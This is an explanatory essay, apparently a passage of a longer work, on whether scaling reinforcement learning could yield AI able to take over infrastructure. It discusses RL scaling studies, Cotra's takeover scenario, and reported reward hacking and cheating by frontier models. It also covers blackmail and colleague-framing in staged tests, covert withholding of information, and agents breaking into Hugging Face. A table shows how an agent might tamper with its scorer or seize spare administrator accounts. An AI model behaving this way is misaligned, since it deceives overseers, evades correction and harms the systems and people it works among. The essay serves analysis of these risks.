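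Designing the score can be as hard as building the simulator. An agent rewarded only for finishing the task may never finish it by chance, while one rewarded for steps along the way may learn the wrong thing. Irpan describes a boat-racing game in which the agent collected power-ups instead of finishing the race, because they were worth more points. He thought such cases were exceptions, and that agents much more often got stuck in a poor habit. One simulated two-legged robot, rewarded for moving forward, learned to flip onto its back and push itself along. This casts some doubt on Cohen's assumption that an advanced agent will explore rationally. In 2018 Irpan knew of no exploration method that worked consistently across environments.

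### More computation, deeper networks

If RL improves predictably with computing power, developers can get a better agent by buying more computing power. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) tested whether RL improves this way, using a policy method and critic on Starpilot, a shooting game, and Craftax, a survival and exploration game, both of which generate new levels. They used small training runs to find the best network size and settings for each amount of computation, then checked their predictions on larger runs.

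Average scores in the games rose too unevenly to extrapolate, so the researchers rated the agents like chess players. Two agents attempted the same level, and the higher score counted as a win. Every tenfold increase in computation added about 241 points to the rating in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. On the usual chess scale, a lead of 224 points means winning about 78% of the time. The fitted formulas also imply that the best use of ten times the computation is to train a network about 2.7 times as large on about 3.7 times as much experience.

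Zheng and colleagues then trained an agent for Craftax with 10¹⁹ operations, a hundred times the budget of their main tests of the settings, and it set a record of 54.0%. This is good evidence that RL from scratch can scale predictably within a game, but not that it follows a general law. Zheng and colleagues argue that no such law holds for arbitrary environments. Even in Craftax, the best network size didn't rise steadily with computation. They connect this to ray interference, in which progress on one part of a task delays learning the others.

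Some abilities also appear suddenly. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots to reach commanded positions, using networks with between 4 and 1,024 layers. The robots had no demonstrations to copy. Their algorithm learned to distinguish situations that had followed an action from situations taken from other attempts. Increasing the depth from 4 layers to as many as 64 improved performance two- to fivefold in handling objects, more than twentyfold in some long mazes and more than fiftyfold on some humanoid tasks. The humanoid fell or threw itself towards the target with 4 layers, but walked with 16. In one maze, a 64-layer agent collapsed at a wall that a 256-layer agent vaulted over.

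Deeper networks were also better at combining short routes into longer ones. Wang and colleagues trained a four-legged robot only on journeys of up to 3 units, then set it goals up to about 6 units away. The 4-layer network reached only the easiest goal, while the 64-layer network sometimes reached the hardest. A takeover would require the same kind of ability, but with a much longer combination of steps.

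With the same increase in depth, standard value-learning methods stopped improving at 4 layers or got worse. Adding parameters without losing performance remained difficult in RL generally, according to *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). A better method, whether designed by a person or a machine, can also replace much of the extra size. In *ANCRe* (2026), a 16-layer network with rearranged connections matched or beat one with four times as many layers. The algorithm in *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used half the depth of Wang and colleagues' agents and clearly outperformed them in 7 of 12 environments.

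### More kinds of task

An agent that learned many different tasks might learn something general. In *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one agent on 200 tasks. They had first found that PPO, a widely used policy method, gained little or nothing from larger networks on two simulated robots. PPO did better at every network size when the network also had to predict what would happen next. The multitask agent used value estimates and had to make similar predictions, but it did no planning.

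Obando-Ceron and colleagues then gave the agent 28 tasks it had never seen. Its average score, normalized to make tasks comparable, rose from 0.13 to 0.62 after 200,000 steps of practice on each task. Another agent, which planned with a learned model, went from 0.09 to 0.55. Training on many tasks gave the first agent a useful starting point, but it still needed long practice at each new one.

The 200 tasks also covered only a few kinds of activity. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026), which builds on the same collection, describes it as movement, object handling, navigation and arcade-style games, with each action consisting of 1 to 16 numbers. Nothing in those categories would teach an agent how a company works or how to enter its network. Larger models can still make better use of such collections. In *Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through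 Diffusion Policy Optimization*, Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) reported steady gains from recorded data on many tasks as they increased their model from 1.7 million to 340 million parameters.

### Practising in imagination

A learned model of the world, or world model, might remove the need for a simulator and large numbers of real attempts. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes an agent, Dreamer 4, that learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without playing the game during training. The system first learned to predict the next video frames given the player's mouse and keyboard actions, using 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing. It then learned to imitate the players, and finally practised by RL inside its own predictions.

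In 1,000 hour-long test games, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time and an iron one 29% of the time, but found diamonds in only 0.7%. Experienced human players take about 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions, to get a diamond. The agent also had help with planning, since the researchers gave it a fixed sequence of intermediate tasks leading to the diamond. Its discount factor was 0.997 per step, at 20 steps a second, so a reward one minute away counted for only about 3% of its full value, which is extremely short-sighted by the standards of Cohen's argument.

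The world model is more impressive than the diamond count. It learned to predict the effects of actions quite accurately when only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video came with a record of the players' key presses. In another test, Hafner and colleagues withheld the key presses from two regions of the game that look very different from the rest. The model could still predict the effects of actions there, and it gained most of the accuracy that full records would have added. This suggests that a system can learn how a place works largely by watching it. Hafner and colleagues hope to apply the method to general video from the web.

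Dreamer 4 even did better than an agent built on Gemma 3, a model already trained on a great deal of text and images. The Gemma 3 agent made an iron pickaxe 11% of the time. For this kind of skill, at least, learning to predict video of the game was more useful than that broader training.

### RL at the controls of real equipment

Some RL agents have operated physical equipment, but with narrow powers. In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne reported using one to shape the plasma, a hot, electrically charged gas, in an experimental fusion device. The agent first learned in a simulator. In the real experiments, a conventional controller started the device and, at a set moment, gave the agent full control of its 19 magnetic coils but nothing else. Each experiment ended within seconds.

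Much of the reinforcement learning research on power grids takes place in simulation. RTE, the company that runs France's high-voltage network, has organised competitions in which agents try to prevent blackouts on a simulated grid by rerouting power through substations and adjusting the output of generators. AI4REALNET's plans for real networks include a human supervisor.

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) says RL could in theory distribute electricity more efficiently under certain conditions, including that sensors can measure the important signals and that the system doesn't depend too much on unmeasured factors. Normal grid operation may come close to meeting these conditions. Keeping control of a grid while its owners tried to take it back would not, because the outcome would depend on what engineers, police and soldiers decided to do.

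Gilbert and colleagues also point out that designers choose whether an agent's observations include people. A grid controller that receives only voltages and switch positions has no way to represent an engineer driving to a substation to disconnect it. If it controlled real switches, it could still cause a blackout by mistake. For such agents, such a mistake is a much more realistic danger than a takeover, and it requires no motive or skill at intrusion.

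### Can computing power replace knowledge of the world?

More computing power alone very probably couldn't give these agents the knowledge a takeover would need. It allows more attempts, larger networks and longer searches, but it doesn't add anything to the environment they learn from. With a thousand times the hardware, AlphaZero would play better chess but still have no way to learn about anything outside the game, such as its computer's power supply.

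An experiment by Wang and colleagues illustrates the limit. They trained a deep network and a shallow one on the same experience, which a third agent had gathered. When that agent used a deep network, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one. When it used a shallow network, it explored poorly and both learners did badly, with the deep learner's extra capacity making little difference.

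Developers could instead give the agent a keyboard and a simulated company network, and reward it for breaking in. With 50 keys, there are about 10³⁴ possible strings of 20 characters. Trying them all at a billion a second would take more than 10¹⁷ years, and a break-in usually takes more than one command. The agent would learn from partial successes only if someone wrote a program to recognise and reward them. Showing the agent commands that people have written would be much easier.

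The best case for scaling begins with humans, who learned to understand the world. Cohen reminded the MPs that people had denied that heavier-than-air flight was possible while birds flew around them. He saw no limit short of physics that would keep AI below human level, and thought artificial systems could become as good at outwitting people in geopolitics as they are in games.

The experiments give this case some support. Some abilities appeared only above a certain depth, so the failures of small agents are weak evidence about large ones. The record run in Craftax used fewer operations than the lowest threshold Cohen had suggested to regulators, which leaves a lot of room to scale. Dreamer 4 also offers a possible source of knowledge. A company could train a far larger world model on web video, including software tutorials, factory tours and recordings of control rooms. An agent could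 then practise inside this model for the equivalent of thousands of years, against simulated defenders who never switch it off for good.

That might work, though it would take a vast new body of data as well as more computing power. The model would also have to be right about the details that decide whether an attack succeeds. Dreamer 4's model could use only the last 9.6 seconds, and in its simulations the items a player was carrying sometimes changed for no reason. An agent that practised an attack in a model with such faults could learn a plan that worked only because of them. Video also rarely shows how a particular company has configured its network.

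To learn about organisations and computers from web video, the system would also have to understand the speech and on-screen text, which would make it partly a language model. Developers who want an agent with this knowledge can get it more cheaply by applying RL to a network already trained on text.

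## How are language models turned into agents, and does more training make them more capable?

To train a language model, developers split a huge amount of text into tokens and have a network assign a probability to every possible next token. The network's loss on each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. For example, if a maintenance manual contains the words "close the valve before you start the pump", the loss on "pump" is 0.69 if the network gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the probability was 0.01. To keep the loss low over trillions of tokens, the network has to learn grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal about how organisations work.

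Developers call the result a base model. Finding useful actions through RL takes far fewer attempts when training starts from a base model than when it starts from random keystrokes. If a base model gives each token of a useful ten-token command a probability of 0.5, it will produce the whole command about once in a thousand attempts. But a base model only continues text. If a user asks it how to restart a pump, it may reply with three more questions about pumps, because many web pages contain lists of questions.

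### Training on human preferences

To get answers instead, developers usually have the model imitate some good ones and then apply RL from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and its prediction becomes the reward. The language model is now the policy. For a prompt x and an answer y, training tries to maximise

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

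Here π_θ is the policy with its current parameters θ, r is the reward, and π_ref is the model from which training started. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has drifted from π_ref. It is the average of log[π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over the policy's own answers, and β sets the weight of the penalty for drifting. If training raises the probability of an answer from 1% to 50%, the logarithm for that answer is about 3.9, so with β at 0.1, the penalty reduces its reward by about 0.39.

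The penalty is useful because the reward is only an estimate of what people like. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, point out that language models trained on human feedback often produce text that the reward network scores highly but people rate badly. They also describe an agent that was supposed to grab a ball with a claw but learned to put the claw between the ball and the camera, so that the people rating it thought it had the ball. This looks much like the sheet of paper in Cohen's thought experiment, although the agent could have learned this without any theory about cameras.

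To increase J, a policy-gradient algorithm samples some answers and changes the parameters in proportion to

A(x, y) × ∇ log π_θ(y|x)

The gradient, ∇ log π_θ, is the direction of change in the model's parameters that makes the answer more likely. It is multiplied by the advantage, A, which is how much better the answer did than usual, so good answers become more likely and bad ones less likely. Turner's objection relies on the fact that reward enters this formula only as a multiplier, and the model never has to take it as input or predict it.

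### Rewards from a program

Human raters are slow, expensive and fairly easy to fool. RL with verifiable rewards replaces them with a program that checks the result, for example by comparing an answer with the known one or by running tests on code. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this automatic checking as one reason RL became central to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. These models write out long reasoning before they answer, and the training rewards whatever reasoning leads to a correct result.

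A widely used algorithm for this is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. The model attempts the same problem several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model makes eight attempts, and each earns 1 for success or 0 for failure. If two succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each failure gets about −0.58. GRPO then makes every token in the two successful attempts more likely, including the useless ones, because all tokens in an attempt share the same advantage. If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage rises to about 2.65, so GRPO reinforces a rare success more strongly.

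If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model has used a lot of computing power and learned nothing from it. (The same happens when all eight succeed.)

| Success rate per attempt | Chance that all 8 fail | Average number of groups per group with a success |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 1.1 |
| 10% | 43% | 1.8 |
| 1% | 92% | 13 |
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 125 |
| 0.001% | 99.99% | 12,500 |

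At a success rate of 1%, the model can still learn, but this takes about 13 times as much compute as a problem on which every group is informative. At 0.001%, the model would probably never solve the problem in a whole training run. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) found that it was best to drop groups in which every attempt earned the same reward, and to retire problems once the model succeeded on at least 90% of its attempts. They also left out the KL penalty, as several other large training runs had done.

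### Skills the starting model almost never shows

Success is much rarer on long tasks. Suppose a break-in takes ten steps, and the model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. It completes all ten about once in 1,024 attempts, so fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. Developers could first train the model on the individual steps, where half its attempts earn a reward. If that raises its success rate to 80% a step, it completes the whole break-in about 11% of the time, and about 60% of groups contain a success. Developers can then use RL to train it on the whole break-in. Neither stage of training helps with a step that the model never gets right.

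Developers can also reward partial progress. Suppose all eight attempts fail, but four get through three of the ten steps and four get through only one. If each step earns 0.1, the mean reward is 0.2, and the two kinds of attempt get advantages of 1 and −1, so the model can learn even though every attempt failed. But it may learn to collect the points for the early steps and never finish, as in Irpan's boat race.

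Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, show one way to limit this risk. For questions about long documents, they set the reward to (c + 0.5a) / 1.5, where c is the share of grading criteria an answer meets, and a is 1 if it meets them all and 0 otherwise. An answer that meets nine of ten criteria scores 0.6 and one that meets all ten scores 1, so the last criterion met adds 0.4 to the reward, compared with about 0.07 for each of the others.

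RL may fail to teach a model to combine skills even when the model has already learned each one. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, trained three small language models on artificial tasks that combined several simple skills. Some of the models could reliably perform every skill on its own, but RL didn't improve them at the combined task because they never completed it during training. After the models had trained on a modest number of examples of the combined skills, RL produced large gains. Qu's tasks were deliberately simple, so although the result shows that this failure can happen, we can't tell from it how often it happens in large models. A developer could easily fix the problem, since people have published plenty of worked examples of most useful tasks, including attacks on computer networks.

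### Long tasks with tools and memory

A model answers a maths problem in one long piece of text, whereas an agent works in steps. It writes a command, the scaffolding runs it, and the result is added to a transcript of everything that has happened so far, which becomes the model's next input. This transcript is the agent's short-term memory. When it gets too long, the scaffolding can replace the older parts with a summary or have the agent save notes to a file. The training rule stays the same, except that one reward at the end may now apply to hundreds of commands.

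In their largest step towards office work, Mehta and Chen trained the model in a simulated company with email, chat, calendars, support tickets and files. Another language model compared the final state of these services, and the agent's reply, with a list of requirements. The reward was the share of requirements met, but it fell to zero or below if the agent changed something it should have left alone. On AutomationBench, a set of office tasks that another group had built, the agent's pass rate rose from 14.8% before training to 27.5% afterwards. A large part of what it learned was apparently to look around before acting. Before training, it never opened the inbox or the chat program in 74.3% of the tasks, compared with 41.2% afterwards.

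Training on documents alone also raised the pass rate on AutomationBench by 8 points. But the share of tasks in which the agent broke at least one rule rose from 34.7% to 40%, while training in the simulated company reduced it from 37.3% to 32.5%. The document rewards probably explain the difference, because they contained no penalty for side effects. This is worrying because it shows that an agent can get better at a kind of work it wasn't trained on without getting better at following the rules.

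Some gains didn't carry over at all. A version trained on software tasks rose from 86.9% to 92.1% on one coding benchmark, SWE-bench Pro V2, but stayed at about 73% on another, SWE-bench Verified. Mehta and Chen work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks, so they had an interest in finding that the tasks work.

### What more computing power buys

Reinforcement learning (RL) was at first a small part of the computation used to train a language model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL (a GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for an hour). Khatri and colleagues put this at 3.75% of the computation used in the model's earlier training. They also report that OpenAI increased its RL computation more than tenfold between o1 and its successor, o3.

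To find out what such increases achieve, Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on RL, mostly on maths problems. They found that the pass rate on problems they had held back from training followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (L − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, C is the computation used for RL, and L is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the computation needed to achieve half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. With B at 2, close to the value they reported for their best recipe, a run achieves 94% of its possible gain at four times C_mid and 99% at ten times. Another tenfold increase can add at most the remaining 1%.

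The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run, and the results from the next 50,000 followed it closely. Their recipe, ScaleRL, had a fitted ceiling of 0.61 with a small model of 8 billion parameters, higher than that of any published recipe they compared it with.

That ceiling applies to one model, one set of problems and one recipe, not to RL in general, and Khatri and colleagues raised it in several ways. In an earlier version of the recipe, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised the level it eventually reached. A larger model surpassed the small one's final performance using a sixth of the RL computation. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since revised to cover this work, judges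 model size the most effective thing to increase. So developers who hit a ceiling can often raise it by scaling something else, such as model size.

Companies describe a simpler pattern, in which every tenfold increase in computation adds the same number of points to a model's score. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) says that the model's success on training problems grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of RL steps, and that accuracy also rose smoothly on problems outside the training set. Microsoft AI (2026) likewise designed its training for "sustained log-linear climbs over many thousands of steps". Scores can't keep rising this way forever, because no model can solve more than 100% of the problems. Both companies were also presenting their own products, so they had little reason to report runs that stalled.

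Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the straight line with the S-curve. They fitted both to the first 200 steps of two training runs, then continued to step 350, which nearly doubled the computation. Over the first 200 steps, the two fits were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the run trained only on maths stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on maths and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Predictions were reliable for maths but much less so for coding and planning. Cheng and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model of training, that both formulas are good approximations over a limited range. A good fit is therefore weak evidence about the results of training with a hundred times the computation.

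### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

Higher scores don't settle whether RL teaches a model anything new. It might only make the model more likely to do what it could already do occasionally. Researchers test this by giving the base model many attempts. If its chance of solving a problem is p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, known as pass@k, is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

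Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 10% of the time. Its pass@1 is 10%, but with 64 attempts at each problem it will almost certainly solve all ten. If RL produces a model that always solves six of them and never solves the other four, pass@1 rises to 60%, but pass@64 is also 60%, so the base model does better with enough attempts.

Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that RL-trained models did much better on the first attempt, but base models caught up when they had many attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that RL does harm on problems the base model solves only occasionally, where it can make the model settle on one approach and lose others that would sometimes have worked. Research reviewed in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found that base models already backtracked and checked their work.

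Other results suggest that RL can teach a model to do things its base model couldn't. In the 2025 ProRL study, Liu and colleagues found that much longer RL training let a model solve problems that its base model had not solved even with many attempts. In an experiment by Yuan and colleagues, a model that had already learned two functions, f and g, separately then learned the combination f(g(x)) through RL. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that ordinary RL can't push past the base model's limit because the hardest problems never produce a reward, and proposes to overcome this by controlling the order of the problems.

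Cheng and colleagues got both results from the same model. After RL on maths, it usually did better on the first attempt and worse with 1,024 attempts, especially on other maths problems. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, the share of problems it solved rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. They also sorted the solutions to 240 questions by strategy. The trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, compared with the base model's 3.24, but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in any of the base model's 16 attempts. Some of these strategies may not be new, since one that the base model uses 1% of the time would be missing from 16 attempts about 85% of the time. Cheng and colleagues show that reweighting old strategies is enough to explain both the gains and the losses.

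Qu argues that the answer to this dispute depends on the starting model. If the model sometimes solves the whole problem, RL makes it do so more often. If it has the skills but never combines them, RL may teach the combination, provided the model succeeds at some point during training. If it lacks the skills, it needs more training on text or examples first. That seems right, and it fits the November 2026 edition of *Physics of Language Models*, which reports that a model whose early training contained only error-free maths solutions couldn't learn to correct mistakes in a short later stage. Adding the skill took about as much further training as the original had.

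Whether RL teaches a model new skills or only makes it more reliable matters less for seizing infrastructure than it may appear. Suppose an operation takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will succeed in about 0.6% of its attempts, and one that is right 99.9% of the time will succeed in about 90%. RL could produce that improvement without teaching the model any new step. But people defending a water company would notice most of the base model's failed attempts, and could change the passwords long before one worked. The attacker therefore needs to succeed on the first attempt, and first-attempt success is what RL improves most consistently.

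The dispute matters more for steps that nobody has written about. No text describes an AI system keeping control of a country's power grid while the engineers who run it try to take it back, because that has never happened. Developers would need a simulator to let a model practice this, and someone would have to decide how the simulated engineers act.

### Is scaling enough?

In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Ajeya Cotra argued in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* that scaling up this training would probably lead to an AI takeover unless people took specific measures to prevent it. In her scenario, a company trains a single network, Alex, on tasks ranging from software development to forecasting, using RL on "human feedback and other metrics of performance". Alex comes to understand that it is a machine-learning model and how people train it.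 While people remain in control, Alex earns the most reward by appearing safe and occasionally deceiving them. Later the company lets many copies of Alex run scientific research, and the people nominally in charge understand less and less of what the copies do. Taking control then becomes the better way to secure reward, or almost anything else Alex might want.

If people caught an early attempt, the obvious response would be to give Alex a large negative reward. Cotra thinks this would probably teach it to be more patient, which would hide the warning signs.

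Cotra's conclusion assumes that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that they take only basic precautions against a takeover, and that training larger models on harder tasks eventually produces AI that can advance frontier science by itself, with no change in the basic method. She said that she considered the scaling assumption plausible but wouldn't defend it in the essay, and that she had adopted the other two to see what would follow. She didn't expect events to unfold this way, though she gave more than a 5% chance to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world through an explosion in science and technology, within ten years. Because the essay assumes that scaling is enough, citing it as an argument for that claim is a mistake.

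One early objection was that RL from human feedback works on short tasks with frequent, accurate ratings, whereas a research project may run for months before anyone can tell if it was a good idea. The reply was that in some fields, such as maths, checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Later results support this reply for maths and programming, where verifiable rewards have supplied the "other metrics" in Cotra's description. They don't yet show that RL works for research whose value takes years to judge.

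Her claim that models would come to understand their own situation has held up rather well. Ngo and colleagues make a similar argument, with closer reference to how developers train real models. They found that an early version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of questions about topics such as its own design and training. In 2026 Meta reported that the testing organisation Apollo Research had found Muse Spark more aware of being in a test than any other model it had observed. The model often identified a scenario as an "alignment trap" and reasoned that it should therefore behave honestly. Meta found early signs that this awareness changed the model's behaviour in a small number of tests, none of them about dangerous capabilities. These findings make it more plausible that a language model could consider Cohen's camera hypothesis, since it has read about cameras, computers and reward,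 but they don't show whether it would act on it.

In 2024 Cohen still regarded language models as "not very strong" reinforcement learners that owed their strength to imitation. On the Center for AI Policy podcast he treated a perfect imitator as fairly safe because, although predicting what a person will write may take superhuman ability, the imitator would use that ability to produce something a person could have written. He acknowledged that someone might retrain such a model towards another goal and bring out the hidden ability, but said he wasn't sure how easy that would be.

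Making language models stronger reinforcement learners turned out to be quite easy, at least for problems with checkable answers. OpenAI released o1 in 2024, and companies then increased their RL computation more than tenfold. The best language models can no longer fairly be called "not very strong" reinforcement learners. Cohen's explanation of their strength has held up better, because the pass@k results suggest that much of what RL brings out was already in the base model. But his reassurance about imitators no longer applies to these models, because RL has moved them away from imitation and many developers have dropped the penalty that kept them close to it.

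Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research for many years, considers language models a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. One of his arguments is that errors accumulate. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays on course is (1 − e)^n. If e is 0.1% and the answer is 10,000 tokens long, that chance is about 0.005%. Reasoning models now routinely write that much before giving a correct answer, so most of their errors must be recoverable, and the models do go back and fix them. The argument is out of date, though it was reasonable for models that had never learned to check their work.

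LeCun's other main argument is that text contains too little about the physical world, so a system needs to learn how the world behaves by observing it. He favours learned world models, and his view gets some support from Dreamer 4, which outperformed an agent built on Gemma 3 in Minecraft. More RL on maths and code doesn't address this problem. But a model could fall well short of human-level intelligence and still break into a network, where commands, passwords and manuals are all text. Its limited knowledge of the physical world would be a bigger handicap once it had to keep water flowing through pipes while engineers closed the valves by hand.

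## Do today's models chase their reward against instructions?

RL with verifiable rewards strengthens whatever behaviour the checking program accepts, so a model can learn to satisfy the program without doing the work. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) how models from several developers cheated in this way on tests. They got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or interfering with the set-up of the task. METR didn't think this was a misunderstanding, because the models showed that they knew users wouldn't want them to cheat, and disavowed cheating when asked.

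### Four kinds of misconduct

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. It includes exploiting a badly designed score and interfering with the scorer, which is called reward tampering. Agents also sometimes exceed their authority to get a job done, and in theory they might gather power for later use. Each of these behaviours requires different evidence.

| Behaviour | What the pump agent might do | What would show it |
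|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flawed score | Keep up the pressure only in the street with the sensor | The score is high, but an independent check finds the job undone |
| Tampering with the scorer | Overwrite the sensor's reading | The agent changed the scoring program, its inputs or its records |
| Exceeding its authority to finish a task | Log in to the electricity company's computers to keep the pumps running | The agent knew of a limit and crossed it, and this helped with the task |
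| Seeking power for later use | Create spare administrator accounts | The agent took access its present task didn't need, and kept or hid it |

None of these proves that the agent wants reward. An agent might log in to the electricity company because it cares about the water supply, because it cares about points, or because it wrongly believes it has permission. To tell these apart, testers need a situation in which doing the task and earning the reward require different actions, as when the sheet of paper separated the box from the camera in Cohen's thought experiment.

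### How often do models cheat?

*LLMs are Capable of Misaligned Behavior Under Explicit Prohibition and Surveillance* (2025) describes an experiment in which seven models each took a computerised quiz 25 times. The researchers counted it as cheating if a model tried to alter the quiz program, get round its security or restart the quiz after wrong answers, but not if it only read the program. Some models cheated even though the rules expressly forbade it. With only 25 attempts, though, a model that cheats one time in ten would still have about a 7% chance of not cheating in any of them.

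In July 2026, AISI reported a much larger test. It ran each of five models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, 475 times on offensive cybersecurity tasks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). Each task had clear rules and an intended route to the solution, but The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models took shortcuts or broke the rules. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its runs. AISI found cheating in all its tests of capability, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, has also found that agents can use their tools to cheat, and has built software to search its old transcripts for examples. Undetected cheating can inflate any measure of ability, including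 time horizons.

AISI's results are weaker evidence about why the models cheated. CyberScoop quotes the institute as saying that the models often didn't reason about cheating in their chain of thought, the working a model writes out before it acts. We might expect a model that had calculated that cheating would benefit it to mention this, so the omission suggests habit, although a model can also reason without writing everything down. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when AISI asked the models about their behaviour afterwards, they called it wrong less than half the time. In the other cases, they either didn't recognise it as cheating or weren't candid about it.

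### Does cheating spread to other misconduct?

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether a model that learns to cheat at programming also behaves badly in other settings. They used GRPO to train Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. A correct program would fail these tests, so the model had to cheat to earn reward, and the instructions hinted at how. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time.

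Jose and Stastny then gave the models tests unrelated to programming. An automated auditor put each model through 101 scenarios designed to bring out misconduct. In another test, the model learned that its company was about to install a system for detecting misaligned AI, and it had information it could use for blackmail to stop the installation. In a third, it worked as a trading assistant and could expand its own role by framing a human colleague for breaking the law. Misconduct on these tests rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in models that never did.

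A change in the instructions prevented most of this misconduct. Some models were told during training that reward hacking was acceptable in this case. They still learned to hack, but their misconduct scores were very close to those of models that had never hacked. MacDiarmid and colleagues had already found this method, called inoculation prompting, effective in 2025, in an experiment where models trained without it went on to sabotage safety research. It may not work for every model. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues measured no benefit from it in 2026.

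They also tried to inoculate a model by first training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix flaws. The model came to speak well of reward hacking and defended it in debates. But after the same RL, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents. A model's stated opinions are evidently a poor guide to how later training will affect it.

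These results fit Turner's account of RL better than Cohen's. Models earned their reward by the same kind of cheating with and without the inoculation prompt. If training had only made them pursue reward, permission to cheat shouldn't have affected whether they would later frame a colleague. How the model interprets its own cheating seems to matter. This isn't reassuring, because 24 steps of training were enough to make the models without the prompt behave worse.

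The extent to which reward hacking spreads to other misbehavior also varies between models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that had learned reward hacking sabotaged oversight more often than a version that hadn't. GPT-4o, trained on examples of reward hacking, scored 0% on the main measure of misalignment, although the researchers found more activity in a part of the network associated with a "toxic persona".

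Staged tests such as the blackmail scenario are the main experimental evidence for models protecting themselves or seeking influence, and researchers dispute how much they show. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Lynch, who worked on Anthropic's original blackmail study, concedes that its designers kept closing off the model's other options until the harmful one looked best. He adds that the model could always have accepted being replaced. His colleague Evan Hubinger stresses that the study was a stress test and didn't represent normal use. Such results show that a model can choose blackmail under pressure, but they provide little evidence of how often a model would seek power without that pressure.

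In staged tests in 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research found covert actions by models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, meaning that the models deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to their task. To counter this, they trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. Such training is hard to evaluate because OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of tests like these.

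### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No human had told them to. OpenAI published a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a longer technical report. It also let three outside investigators work on its premises for six days. One of them was Ajeya Cotra, who had imagined the AI system Alex four years earlier. The investigators published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

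The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks. In each one, an agent receives a piece of software with a known weakness and has to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and intended to keep them from contacting each other or the internet. Many of the tasks were impossible (30 to 40%, by the ExploitGym designers' estimate), and 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

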